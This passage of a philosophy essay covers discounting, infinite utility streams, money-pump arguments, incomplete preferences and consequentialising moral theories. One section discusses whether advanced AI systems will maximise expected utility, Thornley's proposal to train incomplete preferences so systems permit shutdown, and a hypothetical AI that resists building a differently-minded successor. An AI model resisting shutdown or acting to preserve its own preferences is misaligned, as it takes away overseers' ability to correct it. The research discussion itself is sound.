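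*The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2013) argues that these reversals follow from being properly forward-looking, rather than from mere weakness of will. A properly forward-looking person cares about her overall well-being in all future periods, not only the pleasure of each moment. An exponential discounter's well-being today is today's pleasure plus ρ times tomorrow's well-being, so the day after tomorrow counts only through its effect on tomorrow's well-being. Suppose instead that a person gives tomorrow's well-being a weight of 0.4 and the following day's a direct weight of 0.2. Pleasure tomorrow then has a weight of 0.4, and pleasure the day after has a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.36. Today she discounts the later day's pleasure by only 10% relative to the earlier day's, but tomorrow she will discount it by 60%.

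### Caring about the next ten years

Some people weigh all outcomes equally up to a cut-off and ignore everything after it. If the cut-off is a fixed date, such as the end of 2050, each date has the same weight whenever the person is choosing, so a single utility function represents the preferences. The choices near the cut-off are odd. On the last day, an aid worker with these preferences would empty a warehouse to help one more patient, though she would have approved of that decision at every earlier date.

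Suppose instead that her cut-off moves with her, so that she always cares about the next ten years and nothing after. In 2030 she can commit a fund to helping 100 people in 2040 or 500 people in 2041. The 500 are beyond her horizon, so she commits it to the 100. A year later both dates are within the horizon, and she would pay to reverse the decision. The moving horizon makes her more patient as the dates approach, the opposite of hyperbolic discounting. Discounting at a constant rate within the ten years wouldn't prevent the reversal, because the weight would still drop to zero at the horizon.

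### Distance in space and in relationship

The same distinction applies to distance in space. Sixty people need help in a village next to the aid worker's base, and a hundred need it in another village fifty kilometres away. If she gives half weight to people fifty kilometres from her, then at the base the near village is worth 60 and the far one 50. When an errand takes her to the far village, that village is worth 100 and the one by her base 30, so her preference reverses. She can avoid the reversal by always measuring distance from her home town, wherever she is, just as the birthday weight stayed the same whatever the day.

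Weights based on relationships don't usually change when someone travels. If person i gives person j's good a weight wᵢⱼ, then i's utility function is the weighted sum of everyone's good. This function is stable as long as the relationships last. It is centred on i, so it differs from everyone else's, as do the utility functions of people who care specifically about their own lies.

Two people who maximize such functions can both end up with less utility than they could have had. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined two parents who can each save either their own child from a harm or the other's child from a greater one. In a version of this case, an aid worker and her colleague each give full weight to people in their own district and half weight to people in the other's. Because of where the supplies are, each can help either ten people in their own district or fifteen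 in the other's. In each cell, her utility comes first and her colleague's second.

| | He helps his own district | He helps hers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She helps her own district | 15, 15 | 25, 12.5 |
| She helps his | 12.5, 25 | 22.5, 22.5 |

Whatever he does, she gets 2.5 more by helping her own district, and the same is true for him. So both help their own and get 15, though each would have got 22.5 if both had helped the other's district. If each gives outsiders a weight of w, this happens whenever a truck can help more people in the other district than at home, but fewer than 1/w times as many.

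Parfit concluded that a morality of special obligations is "directly collectively self-defeating" in such cases and that we should revise it. Both workers' utility functions are still coherent, since both workers satisfy every axiom, and a binding agreement to help each other's district would get them 22.5 each without changing their weights. Parfit's criticism works better as an objection to a moral theory meant to guide both workers, because by that theory's own standards each would do better if neither followed it.

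### An infinite future without discounting

So far, discounting has caused the trouble. If the future is infinite, refusing to discount is what prevents us from writing a utility function.

Think of a stream as a list of well-being levels between 0 and 1, one for each generation. Two requirements seem minimal for someone who cares about every generation equally:

- Pareto: if some generation is better off and none is worse off, the stream is better.
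- Equal treatment: swapping the levels of two generations makes no difference.

If the number of generations is finite, adding up their well-being satisfies both. With infinitely many, most totals are infinite. The long-run average is finite but violates Pareto, because improving the lives of the first million generations doesn't change it.

In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) explored what such axioms imply about impatience. He proved that no complete and transitive ranking satisfies Pareto, equal treatment and continuity together, a result he credited to Yaari. A short argument shows why. In stream x, the first generation has a well-being of 1, and the later generations have every fraction between 0 and 1, one each. Stream y is the same except that the first generation has 0, so x is better by Pareto. We can rearrange y so that the first generation gets 0.9,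 the generation that had 0.9 gets 0.8, and so on down to the one that had 0.1, which gets 0. By equal treatment, the new stream is exactly as good as y, but every generation's level is within 0.1 of its level in x. With smaller steps, we can bring streams exactly as good as y as close to x as we like, so by continuity x can't be better than y, which contradicts Pareto.

Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued function satisfies both Pareto and equal treatment, even if we give up continuity, as the colleague who puts honesty first does. Their proof resembles the one about the follower of Mill, whose preferences needed more gaps than the number line has room for.

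1. List the fractions between 0 and 1 and assign one to each generation. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which a generation has a well-being of 1 if its fraction is below r, and 0 otherwise.
2. Raise one generation in x(r) from 0 to 1. The result is better by Pareto, so there is a gap between the utilities of the two streams.
3. Take a larger number s. Infinitely many generations have 0 in x(r) and 1 in x(s). If the generation we raised isn't one of them, swap its level with that of one that is. By equal treatment this changes nothing, and x(s) is now better by Pareto. So the gap for s begins above the point where the gap for r ends.
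4. Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore needs its own gap, and each gap contains a different fraction. There are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

Svensson showed in 1980 that complete rankings with both properties exist. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, outlines Svensson's argument. We first rank one stream above another if it is Pareto-better after we rearrange finitely many of its terms. This leaves many pairs unranked, but a general theorem lets us extend the ranking to every pair. The theorem relies on the axiom of choice, the assumption that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function picking one member from each, even if nobody can state a rule for picking.

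Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, describes a construction that shows what we would have to choose. Compare two streams by their running totals after each generation:

- A = 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- B = 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

A is ahead of B after every odd number of generations and level with it after every even number. A is therefore better if the odd numbers are decisive, but the two are equally good if the even numbers are. To rank all streams this way, we have to choose consistently which part is decisive for every way of splitting the whole numbers in two, and no explicit rule specifies all these choices.

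Zame and Lauwers both prove that the problem isn't limited to the known constructions. According to Zame, almost all of formal economics uses only dependent choice, a weaker axiom that allows an endless series of choices made one after another. With that axiom and the other standard axioms of set theory, we can't prove that a suitable ranking exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, we can't define a ranking and prove that it has both properties. Lauwers reaches a similar conclusion even when each generation's well-being can only be 0 or 1. He quotes Hermann Weyl, who compared such existence proofs to announcing that a treasure exists without disclosing where it is.

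(Zame also argued that such a ranking would have to treat almost all pairs of streams as equally good. Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction to his paper, give a counterexample that strictly ranks almost all pairs. The error doesn't affect the other theorems.)

Each remaining option lacks some desirable property. One rule ranks a stream higher if its running total eventually gets ahead by some fixed amount and stays ahead, but this leaves A and B unranked. Pivato and Fleurbaey's *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (2024) surveys this rule along with others that use averages, enlarged number systems or the position of the worst-off. Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, keeps a complete ranking but gives up strict equality. She requires only that neither the present nor the future alone determine the ranking. Her formula adds a discounted total to a term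 for how well things go in the very long run.

Uncertainty can cause a similar problem without an infinite future. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson 2026) considers someone who values lives equally whenever and wherever they occur, adds up their value and maximises the expected total. If there is any chance that somebody will one day play something like the Pasadena game with lives at stake, the expected value of every option is undefined. Wilkinson thinks a suitable extension of expected value theory can solve this. Discounting alone wouldn't, because someone might play the game tomorrow.

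### Whether one ought to discount

An exponential discounter has a stable utility function and someone who treats infinitely many generations equally has none, but this doesn't show that the discounter is right. Henry Sidgwick thought that the value of a person's happiness can't depend on when he lives, and Ramsey blamed discounting on a weak imagination. Both are claims about what matters and don't depend on whether a utility function exists.

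Koopmans admitted an ethical preference for treating generations alike but gave it up because it was inconsistent with his other postulates. In his Nobel lecture he said that denying distant generations permanently higher consumption was "perhaps a pity, but not a sin" when providing it would require much lower consumption now.

Kenneth Arrow accepted Koopmans's reasoning, "perhaps rather reluctantly" according to Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), and also made a moral argument for discounting. Suppose an investment by the present generation would bring a small benefit to every later one. Without discounting, the benefits add up to more than any finite sacrifice, so the present generation should give up almost everything. Arrow found this unacceptable. But his argument supports a limit on what we can ask of people at least as well as it supports discounting. Permitting people to keep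 enough for themselves would protect the present generation without counting anyone's well-being for less because of when they live.

Lauwers gives an example against discounting. Generations that share a forest can all have a well-being of 0.25 forever. Or the first n generations can hold back and have a well-being of 0.1, and the next n can cut at full capacity and have a well-being of 1, leaving nothing for anyone afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per generation and weights that add up to one, the second plan is worth 0.3025 when n is 80. This is more than the 0.25 from the first plan, so a discounter destroys the forest. A factor of 0.999 only postpones the destruction, since the second plan is then worth the same when n is about 800.

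Some reasons for discounting don't require valuing later people less. If there is a 1% chance each year that humanity will die out, a benefit t years from now has a 0.99ᵗ chance of reaching anyone. Weighting the benefit by that chance gives an exponential discount that reflects only probability. William Stanley Jevons thought sensible people would discount the future only for uncertainty.

Distance in space is harder to defend as a reason in itself for discounting an outcome. People who give extra weight to those near them usually do so because of a relationship or a shared community. A father, for example, doesn't give his daughter's welfare half as much weight after she moves abroad.

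## Whether coherence requires a single utility function

The aid worker's colleague, who would not lie for any number of people, violates continuity, so he is incoherent if "coherent" means satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. He could reasonably ask why he should care. To answer him, "coherent" has to mean something he already has reason to want, and the usual proposal is that coherent people don't defeat their own aims. The argument for a utility function then goes like this:

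1. Unless someone acts as if she were maximising the expected value of one utility function, some series of choices will leave her with less of something she cares about and no more of anything else.
2. A rational person never knowingly makes such a series of choices.
3. So a rational person has one utility function.

Decision theorists call such a series a dominated strategy. In a money pump, the person pays someone else for something she could have kept for free.

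### Paying to stay put

Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a job offer in 1955. A dean has three contracts on his desk.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because one step in rank matters more to her than $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 matters more to her than two steps. She holds contract A. She pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has contract A again and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same swaps again.

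If she knows that only these three offers are coming, she can avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. She would accept the last swap, so accepting the second means ending up with A after paying three fees. She would rather keep C, so she swaps once and stops.

Gustafsson therefore changes the offers:

1. She can pay $20 to keep A and hear no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no charge, and the offers end.
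3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C at no charge or keep A.

She would take C at the third offer, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and paying $20 for A. She prefers to pay, although refusing all three offers would have left her with A for free. She knew every offer in advance and never chose against her preferences. In a longer version of the scheme, she pays more than $1,000,000.

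The argument assumes that she would pay some small amount to get anything she prefers, and that she can predict her later choices. It also assumes that only the options still open to her should affect what she chooses, a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. The offers don't have to be likely, because in Gustafsson's view whether a person is rational can't depend on which situations she happens to meet.

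Her preferences also stay the same throughout. The aid worker who booked the checkpoint road on Monday and paid to leave it on Tuesday lost out for a different reason, since her utility function changed from one day to the next.

This is a strong argument against preferences that run in a circle. But having a utility function takes more than avoiding circles.

### Medicine and schoolbooks

Suppose the aid worker can't compare medicine for forty patients with a crate of schoolbooks for a village. She can choose between them if she must, but that doesn't make her indifferent. If she were indifferent, adding or removing medicine for one patient would give her a preference, and it doesn't. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

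Let A+ be medicine for forty patients, A medicine for thirty-nine, and B the crate of books. She prefers A+ to A and can't compare B with either. She starts with A+, and a trader offers her B for it. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she may accept. The trader then offers her A for B, and she may accept that too. If she makes both trades, she ends up with A when she could have kept A+.

Unlike the professor, she didn't have to make either trade. The philosopher Thornley argues that she can protect herself by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A+, she refuses A and keeps the books. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer A to the books.

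The policy never forces her to choose against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own choices. Suppose she turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. She prefers Y to Z, but the policy rules out Y because it is worse than X. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. She would have foreseen that turning down X could only lead to something worse, so she wouldn't have turned it down.

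If the offers surprise her, she may find that the policy rules out every option still available. Thornley answers that we can then blame the loss on her ignorance instead of her preferences. This is a fair defense of her rationality, but it is less reassuring to someone who deals with traders every day.

The policy also requires her to remember what she has turned down, because that affects what she may do now. Another aid worker with the same preferences who started with the books may swap them for medicine for thirty-nine patients, while she may not, even though both face the same choice. Anyone who accepts decision-tree separability will object to this.

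### What the theorems assume

In 2023 Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems that establish the first step of the argument for a single utility function. Several well-known results are often cited as such theorems.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. | Probabilities are given. |
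| Savage | Preferences that satisfy a longer list of axioms fit expected utility, with probabilities derived from the preferences. | The axioms include completeness and transitivity. |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. | Preferences over what happens in each circumstance are complete and transitive. |

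The first two theorems don't involve losses. The complete class theorem does, but it requires completeness, as a sketch of its proof shows. We write each policy as a list of utilities, one for each circumstance, such as the bridge being up or down. If no available policy dominates the agent's own, we can draw a flat surface between the available policies and those that would dominate the agent's policy. The slope of the surface gives the probabilities. If the agent has preferential gaps, we can't write the lists of utilities.

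Critics in the comments thought Thornley had made too much of this, since every theorem has assumptions. Rohin Shah offered a small theorem of the kind Thornley seemed to deny existed. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for switching between any two states of the world, and no round trip costs her money overall. If she would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, she must demand payment to go from Z to X, or the round trip would cost her money. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it only rules out cyclic preferences. Shah pointed out that it also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch.

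Another critic asked for an example of something powerful that doesn't maximise expected utility and yet never loses anything it values. Without one, the critic argued, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that we can treat a rock as indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete. He then described an agent with a preferential gap, but didn't say what it would do.

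A third objection is that someone who follows Thornley's policy may behave exactly like someone with a utility function, which is why the critics wanted to see behaviour. If the aid worker swaps A+ for the books and then refuses A, her choices fit any utility function that ranks the books at least as high as A+.

But other choices that the policy allows don't fit any function. Suppose she has medicine for thirty-nine patients and turns down the books. Someone then gives her medicine for a fortieth, and she trades all of it for the books. A utility function u would need

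u(A) ≥ u(B), u(A+) > u(A) and u(B) ≥ u(A+)

which is impossible, because B would have to be both no better than A and better than A. Yet she hasn't lost anything by her own standards, since she doesn't consider the books worse than anything she gave up. We could still find a function by including her past choices in the outcomes, but with that much freedom we can find one for any behaviour.

The critics had a stronger argument when they said that an agent with one small gap in its preferences is almost an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that an agent can have any number of gaps and may then behave quite differently.

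About a year later, Thornley answered two common responses. Some people said that by "coherence theorems" they only meant theorems relevant to coherence. Thornley replied that such theorems exist but don't establish the first step of the argument. Shah said that people had merely left out the words "if an agent has complete and transitive preferences", and that the omission was harmless. Thornley disagreed, because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument is supposed to establish. I think he is right, because a theorem that assumes two of the axioms gives no reason to the colleague who asks why he should satisfy them.

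### A pump for people with gaps

Gustafsson agrees that the simple swap of medicine for books and back isn't a convincing money pump, because the aid worker might keep the books. He has a more elaborate scheme that is meant to leave her no way out. Suppose she has medicine for forty patients and knows that a trader will make these offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. She gives up medicine for one patient and keeps the rest.
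2. She gives up medicine for two patients and keeps the rest.
3. She swaps all the medicine for the crate of books.
4. She swaps all the medicine for the same crate with one book missing.

She can't compare any of these amounts of medicine with either crate. At the fourth offer, she might keep the medicine or take the incomplete crate. So if she refuses the third offer, she risks getting the incomplete crate when she could have had the full one, with no chance of getting anything she prefers to the full crate. A cautious person would therefore accept the third offer if she got that far.

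The second offer is therefore a choice between medicine for thirty-eight patients and the full crate, and she might choose either. If she refuses the first offer, she risks ending up with medicine for thirty-eight when she could have had it for thirty-nine, again with no chance of anything she prefers. So she accepts the first offer and gives up one patient's medicine, although she could have kept the full crate by refusing every offer.

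Thornley's policy protects her from this scheme. If she refuses the full crate, she won't later take the incomplete one, so she keeps the medicine for forty. If she refuses to settle for thirty-nine, she won't later settle for thirty-eight. Refusing the first offer is no longer risky, provided she can count on following the policy.

Gustafsson considers a similar approach, on which a person sticks to her plan as long as she doesn't prefer to abandon it. He objects that abandoning it wouldn't be irrational. By the fourth offer, the full crate is no longer available, and she doesn't prefer the medicine to the incomplete crate. If she refused the incomplete crate because she once turned down a better one, she would be caring about a sunk cost.

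This objection shows only that she is permitted to take the incomplete crate. If she is also free to refuse it, she can make a habit of refusing, and if she knows she has the habit, she has no reason to pay the trader. Gustafsson denies this last step, arguing that whether it is rational to refuse the first offer can't depend on what she will do later, so she should be cautious even if she is certain that she would keep the medicine. I find that hard to accept, because it means she should give up a patient's medicine to avoid a mistake she knows she won't make.

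The policy doesn't help the professor with circular preferences. To end up with contract A for free, she would have to turn down C at the third offer, even though she prefers it. Gustafsson considers it irrational to act against the preferences one has at the moment of choice. If the professor instead changes her preferences to fit her plan, they are no longer circular, which was the aim of the argument.

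### The other three axioms

Transitivity also rules out preferences that aren't quite circular. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who prefers three lumps of sugar to one, but is indifferent between one and two, and between two and three, because she can't taste the difference. If each extra lump costs one cent, her preferences become circular. She prefers three lumps for two cents to one lump for nothing, one lump for nothing to two lumps for one cent, and two lumps for one cent to three lumps for two cents. A trader can then exploit her in the same way as the professor was exploited.

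For independence, suppose the aid worker prefers medicine for 100 patients for certain to an 80% chance of medicine for 150. She also prefers a 20% chance of medicine for 150 to a 25% chance of medicine for 100. Many people have preferences like these, but they violate independence, because each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first.

She is waiting for a convoy that has a 25% chance of getting through. If it does, there is an 80% chance that it carries medicine for 150 patients, and otherwise it is empty. Unless she pays the trader a small fee now, he will offer her medicine for 100 patients in exchange for the unopened cargo if the convoy gets through. She knows she would accept. Refusing to pay therefore leaves her with a 25% chance of medicine for 100, which she likes less than her current 20% chance of medicine for 150, so she pays.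 She could have kept that 20% chance for free by refusing both the fee and the exchange.

The colleague who never lies violates continuity. He would give up one patient's medicine to avoid any chance of a lie, however small. Gustafsson thinks this is almost as bad as being open to a money pump, because a trader can collect a fixed payment from him in return for almost nothing. But the colleague gets a smaller chance of lying, which he values more than any number of patients. He has lost nothing by his own standards, so this argument gives him no reason to change.

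Gustafsson's arguments also depend on one another. The argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the argument for the full independence axiom assumes completeness and transitivity, and the argument for continuity assumes all three. Anyone who rejects completeness can therefore resist much of the case for the other axioms. The money pumps against the professor and the aid worker with the convoy still work, because neither needs completeness.

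### A set of utility functions

People who can't compare every pair of options may still have orderly preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that if we keep the other standard axioms, a set of utility functions can replace the single one. (They assume that the possible prizes form a compact metric space, which any finite list of outcomes does.) The agent finds L at least as preferable as M exactly when

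EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every utility function u in the set

where each EU uses its own u. If some functions in the set favour L and others favour M, she has a preferential gap.

Suppose the aid worker thinks that avoiding a lie is worth at least twenty patients and at most sixty, but no number in between seems better to her than any other. Her set contains every function

u = (people helped) − k × (lies told), with k between 20 and 60

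To find her preferences, we only need to check the two ends of the range.

| Extra people the lie would help | Gain from lying if k = 20 | Gain from lying if k = 60 | Her preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −10 | −50 | Not to lie |
| 40 | 20 | −20 | None |
| 41 | 21 | −19 | None |
| 70 | 50 | 10 | To lie |

Each function has its own exchange rate, but she has no single rate. No number of people would make up for a lie in a way that left her exactly indifferent. At forty people she has no preference, and she still has none at forty-one. The same is true of risk. If a road carries a 10% chance of having to lie, she prefers to take it for six or more extra people and to avoid it for two or fewer, and she has no preference when the number is three, four or five.

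Dubra and colleagues show that the set of utility functions is unique in a well-defined sense, although we can add some functions without changing any preference. For example, adding the average of two functions already in the set changes no preference, because whenever both favour an option, their average does too.

Their rule allows a strict preference for L over M if at least one function in the set gives L a higher expected utility and none gives it a lower one, so some functions can give the two equal expected utility. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, identifies the preferences that a compact set of functions can represent under a stricter rule, where the agent prefers L to M only if every function gives L a higher expected utility.

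A set of functions suits someone who thinks lying and helping people can't be measured precisely against each other, but it still has precise boundaries. The aid worker now has two, at twenty and sixty, and someone who found a threshold of exactly thirty arbitrary may find these arbitrary too.

She still has to act when she has no preference. A commenter on Thornley's argument suggested that she could pick one function at random before a series of choices and follow it to the end. This would keep her from pursuing dominated strategies and make each series of choices fit a single utility function. But a different function might guide the next series, and none of them would represent her preferences, because each would fill in the gaps.

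### Predictions about AI

Many people in this debate want to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. If such systems avoid dominated strategies, and doing so requires a utility function, we know before anyone builds them that they will have one. Thornley opposes this inference because he thinks that training AI systems to have incomplete preferences might ensure that they let people shut them down. He thinks researchers overlooked this idea because they believed such systems would have to be exploitable. He adds that systems trained in the usual way may still maximise expected utility, and that systems that don't can still be dangerous.

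Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the prediction for AI systems with cognitive abilities roughly comparable to ours. He rejects it partly because nobody has a true money pump for continuity. But he suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds for modelling how such systems behave, so he and Thornley disagree about that axiom.

Bales also doubts that developers or competition would remove every exploitable preference. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are circular even if no member's are.

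Protection from money pumps may not be worth much, because an exploiter has to know the system's preferences and have the right goods to trade. An exploiter can also use fraud, threats or better information against agents who satisfy every axiom. Satisfying the axioms takes computing power and effort that developers could use for something else. An AI system with circular preferences might not want to build a successor without them. If it prefers C to A and its successor prefers A to C, the successor will sometimes pay to swap C for A, which the original system considers worse.

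Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation may push AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility without making them fully do so. This doesn't refute Gustafsson, because he is asking what rationality requires and considers it irrelevant whether anyone will ever meet a money pump. But it means that even a successful argument about rationality wouldn't settle how AI systems will behave.

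We can test existing systems for coherence instead of predicting it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes three tests for language models. The tests use only the model's answers to invented problems, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

| Test | What the model does | What a perfect score means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De Finetti | States probabilities for related events | Some consistent set of probabilities fits its answers. |
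| Afriat | Spends budgets on goods at various prices | Some utility function fits its purchases. |
| Echenique–Saito | Spends budgets on claims that pay out in different circumstances | One set of probabilities and one utility function together fit its purchases. |

The first test measures how much a gambler could be sure of winning from the model for each dollar staked. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance. A gambler who stakes half a dollar against each wins five cents whether or not it rains, so the model's penalty is 0.05.

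The second test can be illustrated with an aid worker who has $10 to spend on medicine and books on each of two days.

| | Price of medicine | Price of a book | What she buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 medicines, 4 books | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 medicines, 2 books | $8 |

Each day she could have bought the other day's basket and had $2 left, so no utility function that increases with each good fits both choices. If she had bought the baskets in the opposite order, she would have had the same six medicines and six books for $16 instead of $20. To calculate the test's score, we multiply her budgets by a fraction before working out what else she could have afforded. The score is the largest fraction that produces no contradiction. Hers is 0.8, and a perfectly consistent buyer scores 1.

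Andrews reports other people's experiments and runs none of his own. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave a version of the second test to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Its average scores for decisions about risk, time, social preferences and food were above 0.997, higher than people's in comparable experiments. But each problem involved only two goods and there were relatively few budgets, so a test with more of both might find more inconsistencies. Tak and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models often violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but do much better when they reason at greater length. Nobody seems to have given a language model the third test.

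A model can get a low score without making a mistake by its own standards. A model with preferential gaps could avoid losses by following Thornley's policy, but only if it remembered what it had already turned down. If it answers each problem without seeing the others, it can't follow the policy, and its arbitrary choices may contradict one another. Its answers would then be inconsistent on the test, even though none of them, taken alone, went against its preferences.

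## What an equivalent utility function does and does not show

Suppose the formula with k = 30 fits everything the aid worker would choose, including her choices about risk. We can then fairly describe her choices by saying that her rule against lying was always a tradeoff. We need a further argument to conclude that she is really a consequentialist, and philosophers have offered different ones, depending on why they want to consequentialise a moral theory.

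### Three reasons to consequentialise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three motives. "Earnest" consequentialisers, such as Sen and Portmore, want a better moral theory. They argue as follows.

1. Utilitarianism often gives terrible verdicts, but it contains a compelling idea: it is never wrong to bring about the best outcome.
2. Theories built on rules give better verdicts but abandon that idea.
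3. A ranking on which the agent's own lies and killings count as especially bad keeps the better verdicts and the idea.
4. Nothing equally compelling is lost.
5. So the new theory improves on both of the old ones.

"Notational" consequentialisers, above all Dreier, want to show that there was never a choice to make.

1. Every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible case.
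2. Two theories that always give the same verdicts are one theory in two notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are one temperature.
3. So the line between consequentialist and other theories marks no important difference.

"Pragmatic" consequentialisers, such as Lazar, treat the ranking as a tool. They turn a rule into a ranking of outcomes so that they can use decision theory to work out what the rule requires under risk. Colyvan, Cox and Steele also use this method, but admit that their models misrepresent or obscure a deontologist's reasons.

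S. Andrew Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that the earnest and notational arguments can't both succeed, because if a theory and its counterpart are the same theory, neither can be more attractive than the other. Dreier also suggests that we have no idea of a good outcome apart from the idea of what to choose. If so, "it is never wrong to bring about the best outcome" is true by definition and gives nobody a reason to change their mind. The pragmatic argument is compatible with either of the others because it contains no claim about what is right.

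### Functions that fit too much

A common objection is that utility functions are too easy to fit to be informative. Rohin Shah raised it against the prediction that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility and will therefore pursue goals. Any system, even the twitching creature, maximises some utility function over whole histories of the world, so knowing that a system maximises one doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

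The answer is to restrict which utility functions are allowed. Suppose the aid worker will pass ten checkpoints. Lying at the first would let her reach 5 extra people, lying at the second would let her reach 10, and so on up to 50 at the tenth. She can lie or refuse to lie at each checkpoint, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of choices.

| What the theorist may use | Patterns it can fit |
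| --- | --- |
| Any function over whole histories | 1,024 |
| People helped − k × lies, with a new k at each checkpoint | 1,024 |
| People helped − k × lies, with one fixed k | 11 |

With a fixed k, she lies whenever the gain is above some cut-off, and the cut-off can fall in only eleven places. If her choices match one of those eleven patterns, we have learned something about her, and after a few checkpoints we may be able to predict her remaining choices.

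The content comes from the function's simplicity and stability, neither of which von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require. The theorist must also add an assumption from outside about which differences between outcomes count, as with Maurice's trips. For example, the theorist might assume that the agent cares about lies and people but not about the day of the week.

Moral theories raise the same problem. Hurley, in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, points out that a ranking copied from a theory's verdicts, such as the one the Footian Procedure produces, can be an "explanatory fifth wheel". A formula with a fixed k at least does more than copy the theory's verdicts.

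### Same verdicts, different theories

Dreier supports the notational argument with an example from Rawls, who held that equality in an outcome helps make the act that produces it right, but doesn't make the outcome good. A consequentialiser would say that equality does make the outcome good. Since equality helps make the same acts right in both theories, the two sides seem to disagree only about the word "good".

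That seems right about equality, but Schroeder offers a theory of Nozick's for which it is much less plausible. The theory requires us to maximise the happiness of all living beings but never to sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. We may sacrifice an animal if the benefit is greater than the loss. Happiness comes in amounts, and we can trade one creature's against another's, whereas the ban on sacrificing people only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who holds this theory has a good reason to call happiness "goodness" and to call the ban something else.

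Two theories can also agree about every clear case and still disagree about an unclear one. Portmore adapts an example from Jackson and Smith in which a woman called Lupe said at a party, "I will vote for Candidate X." Nothing about the context settles whether she was promising or predicting, and there is no hidden fact that would settle it. Suppose she has made no other promises, and that a different candidate would do more good. Compare two absolute principles:

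- Never do anything that makes it true that you have broken a promise.
- Put making it true that you have broken no promise ahead of every other aim.

If she clearly promised, both principles require her to vote for X, and if she clearly didn't, both leave her free. In the actual case the principles differ. If she votes for the other candidate, it isn't true that she has broken a promise, because it isn't true that she made one, so the rule allows it. But it also isn't true that she has broken no promise, so the aim forbids it.

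Dreier could reply that the two theories were never equivalent, since they give different verdicts in a possible case. But then we can't show that theories are equivalent by checking the cases people usually discuss. A defender of the rule could also reword it to match the aim. To decide whether to, she would have to ask why promises bind us, and she can't learn that from the verdicts on clear cases.

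Even theories that require the same acts may stop agreeing if someone's beliefs change. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares utilitarianism with the view that right acts are those God wills. If someone holds this view and thinks that God is perfectly good and wills the greatest happiness, her theory requires exactly the same acts as utilitarianism. But if she became convinced that God wills us to torture children for fun, she would have to conclude that doing so was right, while a utilitarian wouldn't have to change any moral views.

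Ranking outcomes also doesn't settle what someone ought to do. In an example of Frank Jackson's, wonderful things will happen if he raises both arms, dreadful things if he raises only the left, and nothing much otherwise. He could raise both, but if he raises the left, he will not in fact raise the right. Philosophers who agree about how every outcome ranks still disagree about whether he ought to raise his left arm. Some say he ought not to, because the result would be dreadful. Others say he ought to, because raising it is part of the best thing he can do.

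### Whether the weight explains the rule

A theorist who found k by asking the aid worker when she would lie can't then tell her that lying is wrong because it lowers utility by 30. W. D. Ross made a similar point about promises in 1939. He argued that even if broken promises are bad, we should think so only because it is wrong to break a promise. On this view, consequentialisers are mistaken when they explain the wrongness of an act by how bad it is.

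Notational and pragmatic consequentialisers can accept this, since they don't use the ranking to explain anything. Earnest ones need a source for the weights other than the verdicts. They ask which outcomes the agent ought to prefer, then adjust those judgements and their moral verdicts until they fit. Suppose a theory holds that a father should turn his daughter in to the police, but it seems that he ought to prefer the outcome in which he doesn't. An earnest consequentialiser has to revise either the verdict or the judgement about what he ought to prefer, and may end up with a theory that no longer matches the original. For rules about lies and promises, the usual independent ground for the weights is that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do.

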